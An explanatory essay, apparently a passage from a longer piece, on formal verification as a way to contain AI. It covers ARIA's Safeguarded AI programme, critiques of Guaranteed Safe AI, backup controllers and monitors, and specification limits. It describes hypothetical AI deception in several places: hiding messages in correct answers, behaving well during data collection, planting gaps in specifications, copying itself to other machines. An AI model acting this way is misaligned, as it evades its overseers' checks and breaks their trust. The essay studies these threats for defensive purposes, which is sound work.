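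*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal as a way to contain an AI, not to give it good goals. The method is meant for systems that may be too dangerous to talk to directly, perhaps because they could manipulate people or copy themselves to other computers. It is not meant for an AI that could discover and exploit new physical principles by thought alone, because such an AI could find effects that the world model left out. The paper recommends the method for power grids, supply chains and research processes, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals will do.

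So the version of the argument with the most detailed engineering behind it excludes much of what people fear from superhuman AI and much of what they want from it. The systems it does cover could still be valuable if they kept infrastructure running while other AI systems tried to attack it.

### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out in 2024 to demonstrate such gatekeepers in a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple directed the programme, which had a budget of £59 million (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a strand that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the needed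 abilities anyway.

ARIA later dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems too. The projects were meant to show that a gatekeeper is a much safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat interface. That would have mattered most if developers had kept the riskiest models off the open market, but ARIA says the pace of progress falsified the hypothesis that they would. The programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* by Nora Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, now an adviser, as director.

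The £18 million for specialised AI has gone into open-source tools that would let large numbers of AI agents build formal models and proofs. Most of the new applied work is in cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure, including code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further call offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) argues only that defenders could concentrate on other routes of attack if proof closed off some of the software ones. Kosoy also had a grant from the programme, but ARIA's *Funded projects* now marks that grant and several others as closed.

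Ammann expects the programme to finish at the end of 2027. She still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but the programme seems unlikely to demonstrate a gatekeeper for a highly capable AI before it ends. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics. It did not report that gatekeepers had failed, so the change is only weak evidence about whether they could work. Because of the change, the money is now going mainly to systems like seL4, where the precedents are strongest.

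### Proofs about symbols and the landing on Mars

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers from AI are in the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool called PropCheck to verify the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. They guaranteed that the software would not fail because of its own bugs. Nobody had proved that the rover would land safely, or even that the computer would keep working if a transistor failed.

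About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes around 20% of the risk to software. If those figures applied to a new mission, perfect software would reduce its chance of failure from 50% to 40%. Dickson expects proof to reduce the risk from AI by about as much, and argues that guarantees about physical outcomes, such as a proof that a self-driving car won't crash, would be so valuable that engineers would already be using them if they were practical.

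*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that its guarantees concern a model, but replies that a model can be trustworthy without being exact. A conservative model might say only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. What matters is that the model allows for everything that could really happen:

- If every real future is among the futures that the model allows, and none of the futures that the model allows is harmful, then no real future is harmful.

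The seL4 proof already treats user programs this way, and control engineers do something similar when they calculate stability margins. Dickson is right that nobody has proved an aircraft safe, but aircraft show that proofs about a model can be very useful when engineers also know roughly how wrong the model could be.

For most of the dangers people associate with AI, they don't know this. The conservative argument needs every real future to be inside the model, an empirical claim the verifier can't check. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of disaster in the model is at most one in a million, but experts think there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. Then the lowest limit the verifier can honestly give is about 1%, and further proof can't lower it.

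### The DNA synthesiser

Both sides use machines that make DNA to order as a test case. Tegmark and Omohundro want such a machine to run only with a proof that it is safe. Dickson points out that in 2022 a leading simulation of a living cell covered only 20 minutes of an artificially simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion far more complicated cells, and a virus can take years to do its harm. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

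*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a proof could use a much simpler property. A virus has to get into human cells to infect anyone. Someone could model whether any protein that the DNA encodes would let the virus in by pairing with any protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would, the virus can't infect people, and nobody needs to simulate a body. Conservative models usually reject some safe cases, and this test would reject some harmless DNA, including some useful gene therapies.

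This improves on simulating a body, but it answers a smaller question. DNA can do harm by other routes. Someone could use gene-editing tools to insert it directly into a person's cells, for example, and a wheat disease could cause a famine without entering a human cell. The calculation would also need a reliable model of how any two proteins interact, including the different versions of those proteins that people have. An even narrower property would be that the machine never makes any pathogen on a fixed list. Engineers could probably prove something close to that today, but the proof would not cover a new pathogen designed by an AI.

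Whenever defenders answer an objection by choosing a narrower property, the proof likewise tends to become more feasible, and people have to find other protection against whatever it no longer covers.

### Backup controllers and monitors

A gatekeeper might be able to verify a plan for the next few seconds but not for the next year. The defence of Guaranteed Safe AI suggests adding a simple backup controller that engineers understand well. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still take over safely.

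Suppose that an AI runs a chemical reactor that must stay below 100 degrees. The heater can't raise the temperature by more than 2 degrees a minute. If the backup takes over, the reactor may warm by another 2 degrees before it starts to cool, so the backup can rescue it from anything up to 97 degrees with a degree to spare. Once a minute, the gatekeeper applies this rule:

- At 93 degrees or below, the AI may continue, because two more minutes can't take the reactor above 97.
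- Above 93 degrees, the backup takes over a minute later.

If the reactor was at 93 degrees or below a minute ago, it is at most 95 now and will be at most 97 when the backup takes over. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the AI does with the heater, including deliberate sabotage, because the heater, not the AI, sets the 2-degree limit.

Engineers could also add a runtime monitor, which compares sensor readings with the world model's predictions and switches to the backup if they disagree. One example in the defence is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The designers couldn't easily model the soft rubber on the bat, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot went on to beat most human players. Nobody had proved how accurate the springs were, but a monitor could have detected if the ball started to behave differently from the simulation.

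A robot that misjudges a ball can play the next point. A monitor helps only if the first visible error leaves enough time to recover, and the Gripen's behaviour changed so abruptly that its pilot had very little time. Engineers also have to know which states the backup can recover from. In the reactor, a single temperature determines this. If an AI advised a government on a war, nobody could say which decisions were still reversible, and switching the AI off would not undo the decisions already made.

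### What an AI could hide in a correct answer

Critics also worry that an AI could put a hidden message or a subtle trap into an answer that passes every check. If a gatekeeper would accept any of 1,023 schedules, and the AI may also decline to answer, the AI has 1,024 options. Its choice can carry up to 10 bits of information, since 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. At one request a day, that is up to 3,650 bits a year, or about 450 characters of text.

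*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only acceptable one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. For a grid, people might get a unique answer by asking for the cheapest schedule, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, they could instead limit the number of acceptable answers.

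Requiring a superhuman AI to prove that its plan is the best one is a good reply to the worry that it would choose the worst plan that passes. The requirement removes almost all of the AI's discretion, so it suits problems where people can define the best answer but can't find it. However, proving that a power grid schedule is the cheapest is usually much harder than proving that it overloads no lines. If people defined "best" badly, the AI would also have to give them the one answer that fit that definition.

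### Billions of parameters

Hatfield-Dodds has no objection to formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates claim too much. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Researchers also can't simplify the problem by treating the parameters as exact numbers. In the standard 64-bit floating-point format, a computer that adds 1 to 10<sup>16</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>16</sup> gets 0, because the format can't represent 10<sup>16</sup> + 1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic could therefore fail to hold for the model people run.

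*Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, was more optimistic and disputed the idea that formal methods can't scale to frontier models. According to its abstract, new methods can certify properties such as how likely a model is to write insecure code or take part in catastrophic conversations, with better guarantees about new cases than ordinary testing gives. Such guarantees can be more informative than a benchmark score. But they usually concern inputs drawn from a stated distribution, which attackers don't follow, and nobody has proved that a frontier model is safe on every input.

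Dalrymple and colleagues avoid the problem because their verifier examines outputs instead of parameters. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the difficulty, since someone must now show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why they expect it not to. Defenders of the approach answer that all approaches to safety rely on assumptions about the world, and that theirs are at least written down for others to inspect. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) similarly argues that verification makes people's partial understanding of a system more rigorous but does not complete it.

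The better use of the time probably depends on the application. Grid engineers already have good equations, so a verifier can find dangerous combinations of events that a discussion would miss. For an AI that gives advice on any subject, deciding what to put in the model would be nearly all of the useful work, and the proof would add little.

Hatfield-Dodds has a separate objection to replacing general AI with verified software. Machine learning does some things better than any program people know how to write, so developers who gave it up would fall behind. A tool also wouldn't remain just a tool for long, because someone could ask it for the best next action, have a robot carry it out, and repeat. The verified parts would still work as proved, but the whole system would be an agent that nobody had verified.

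### Who would write the specification

Galois, a software verification company, has argued that few systems have a natural specification. A sorting program has one because everyone agrees on what it means for a list to be in order. Ciphers, compilers and programs that read a standard file format also have one. An office calendar or a social network doesn't, and its developers mostly learn what they want by building it and hearing users' complaints. Researchers chose to verify kernels, compilers and ciphers partly because someone could say what those systems should do, so the famous precedents are a biased sample of software.

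In the next stage, people and AI systems try to agree on what they want. Aran Nayebi models them as a group that has to reach approximate agreement on a set of objectives with high probability. Nayebi proved that, for some sets, the amount the members have to communicate grows at least in proportion to the number of objectives, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

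That sounds manageable for ten objectives, but "all human values" could involve a vast number of them. If 100 yes-or-no facts about a situation could affect what people want, there would be 2<sup>100</sup> possible situations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. If each required one bit of discussion, a channel carrying a billion bits a second would need about 40 trillion years to cover them all.

The theorem is about the hardest cases and doesn't show that human values are among them. People's wishes follow patterns, so a rule like "don't poison anyone" settles an enormous number of situations at once. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small number of important objectives instead of trying to encode everything. Nayebi later designed an AI that ranks a few such objectives, including deferring to people and leaving its off switch alone, above whatever task it has. This fits the defenders'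 preference for narrow properties, since their specifications would list the states a system must never enter and leave others to decide what it should achieve.

A machine can satisfy a list of prohibitions by doing nothing. The main theorems about seL4 and CompCert would also hold for useless systems, but people could rule those out with a stricter specification or ordinary tests. But with a superhuman AI, the useful actions are the ones whose consequences are hardest to specify.

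### Four tests of the comparison

How far a precedent applies to AI depends mainly on whether anyone can write down the property they want, whether the designers built the system with proof in mind, whether anyone can model its environment, and whether the system itself might work against the proof.

| System | Wanted property written down? | Designed for proof? | Surroundings modelled? | Might it work against the proof? |
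|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Yes | Yes | Programs yes, hardware partly | No, but the programs it confines might |
| CompCert | Yes | Yes | Yes, as two formal languages | No |
| Proof checkers | Yes | Yes | They have almost none | No, but a proof's author might |
| Ciphers | Yes, as a game | Usually | Only the attacks in the game | No, but attackers do |
| Unstable aircraft | Yes, near steady flight | Partly | Yes, approximately | No |
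| Cepheus | Yes, as money won | Its strategy is small enough to check | Completely | No, but opponents do |
| ACAS Xu networks | A few narrow properties | No | Partly | No |
| A superhuman AI trained like today's models | Only in part | No | For a few tasks | Possibly |

The ACAS Xu networks are the most encouraging case for someone who hopes to verify trained systems, because nobody designed them for proof. But they were tiny, and they copied a table that people had already computed. In every other case, the designers gave up something to make a proof possible. Tegmark, Omohundro and Kosoy implicitly accept this tradeoff, since they want people to deploy a different kind of AI from the one that companies now train. That makes their argument from the precedents stronger, but the argument applies to a kind of system that doesn't exist yet and would have to compete with existing ones.

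An aircraft maker can't save money by skipping certification, because regulators in almost every country would ground the airliner. AI developers face no comparable worldwide rule. Ammann cites the fading prospect of international agreement as a reason ARIA changed its plan, so this difference has already affected what researchers work on.

In every precedent that has an intelligent adversary, the adversary is outside the verified system (see the last column). Hostile programs attack the kernel and attackers try to break the cipher, but neither the kernel nor the cipher has plans. A goal-directed AI might be both the system and the adversary. It could behave well while people collected the data for its world model, suggest a specification with a gap it could exploit, or look for actions whose effects the model leaves out.

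Like any other attacker, the AI could get around a sound proof only by exploiting a false assumption. But unlike most attackers, who start outside the system, an AI that helped write its own specification or world model would have worked on those assumptions itself.

Engineers can restore the usual arrangement by treating the AI as the hostile program and verifying only the container. The precedents then apply much more directly, because people can design the container so that its properties can be proved, and can write down what it must prevent. But the four tests then apply to the container, and the AI inside it is still just as hard to specify.

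A proof may also fail to describe the machine people are using. Dickson points out that someone chatting with an AI over the internet can't tell whether it is the system in the proof, or whether the hardware contains a secret change. The defenders propose to bind each proof to a particular system with cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant chips. This is one of the easier objections to answer in principle, since companies already sign software in a similar way, but the proposal also requires trusting the chip makers and the people who hold the signing keys.

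### What people did without AI

The claim that human theory could certify a superhuman AI also depends on how much of the work humans must do themselves. In each precedent, a person conceived the theory, a person or machine wrote the proof, and a person or machine checked it.

People developed nearly all of the theory without AI. Aleksandr Lyapunov published his work on stability in 1892, Shannon proved that the one-time pad is secure in the 1940s, and Goldwasser and Micali defined semantic security in 1982. They had plenty of time, because the theory usually came long before its most demanding uses. For example, sixty years passed between Turing's talk on checking a large routine and the seL4 proof.

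These theories concerned machines that people had designed, or objects that obeyed known physical laws. KataGo, which mostly taught itself to play, is a better comparison for a trained AI, and nobody has a theory that predicts when it will misjudge a position. Researchers discovered its weakness against rings of stones by training another program to beat it. The record is therefore good evidence that unaided people can find theories of machines they design, but almost no evidence that they can do so for skills that emerge from training.

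Unaided people are much less impressive at writing long proofs. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years even with a proof assistant, and no person could have written the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples. The computation behind Cepheus would have taken a single processor core about 900 years. AI systems now write proofs of many millions of lines. In a comment on Dickson's post, Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would be as good at proving theorems as someone with a PhD by 2026, and predicted that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. AI has gone well past that forecast, but the safety applications so far have been mostly in software and have not included the behaviour of AI in the physical world.

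Checking proofs is the part of this work that people do worst. Experts read the proof for OCB2 for 14 years without noticing that it was wrong. Almost all the strongest guarantees in software rely on a program to check the steps, so for decades "human theory" has depended on machines to do the checking.

People therefore don't need to certify a superhuman AI entirely by themselves. An AI can safely write a proof, because a small, well-tested program will reject it if a step is wrong. Dalrymple adds that during training, a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. *Accountable partial understanding* requires that people be able to inspect the evidence independently of the AI that produced it.

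Dickson doubts that AI will help as much with modelling and specification, which are harder to check. He expects substantial help with them only from superhuman AI, by which time people would already need the guarantees. The defenders expect ordinary AI assistants to be useful much sooner, for example by suggesting parts of a model or looking for cases where a specification gives a surprising result. Dickson's timetable looks too pessimistic now that AI agents have written formal descriptions of parts of CPython and helped to prove large programs correct. But the agents could check their description against CPython, and there is nothing comparable to check a definition of harm against.

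An AI's help with the theory is therefore harder to use safely than its help with the proof. The checker rejects a mistaken proof, but it may accept a valid proof that rests on a bad definition. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and part of ARIA's programme is to help people examine them.

Goldwasser and Micali examined a definition this way themselves when they rejected the obvious definition of secrecy, which let a cipher reveal half the message. They saw the gap because they understood what people want from a cipher. If an AI proposed a 10,000-line definition of a safe plan, a similar gap could be anywhere in it, and the people reading it might not know enough about the plans to recognise the gap.
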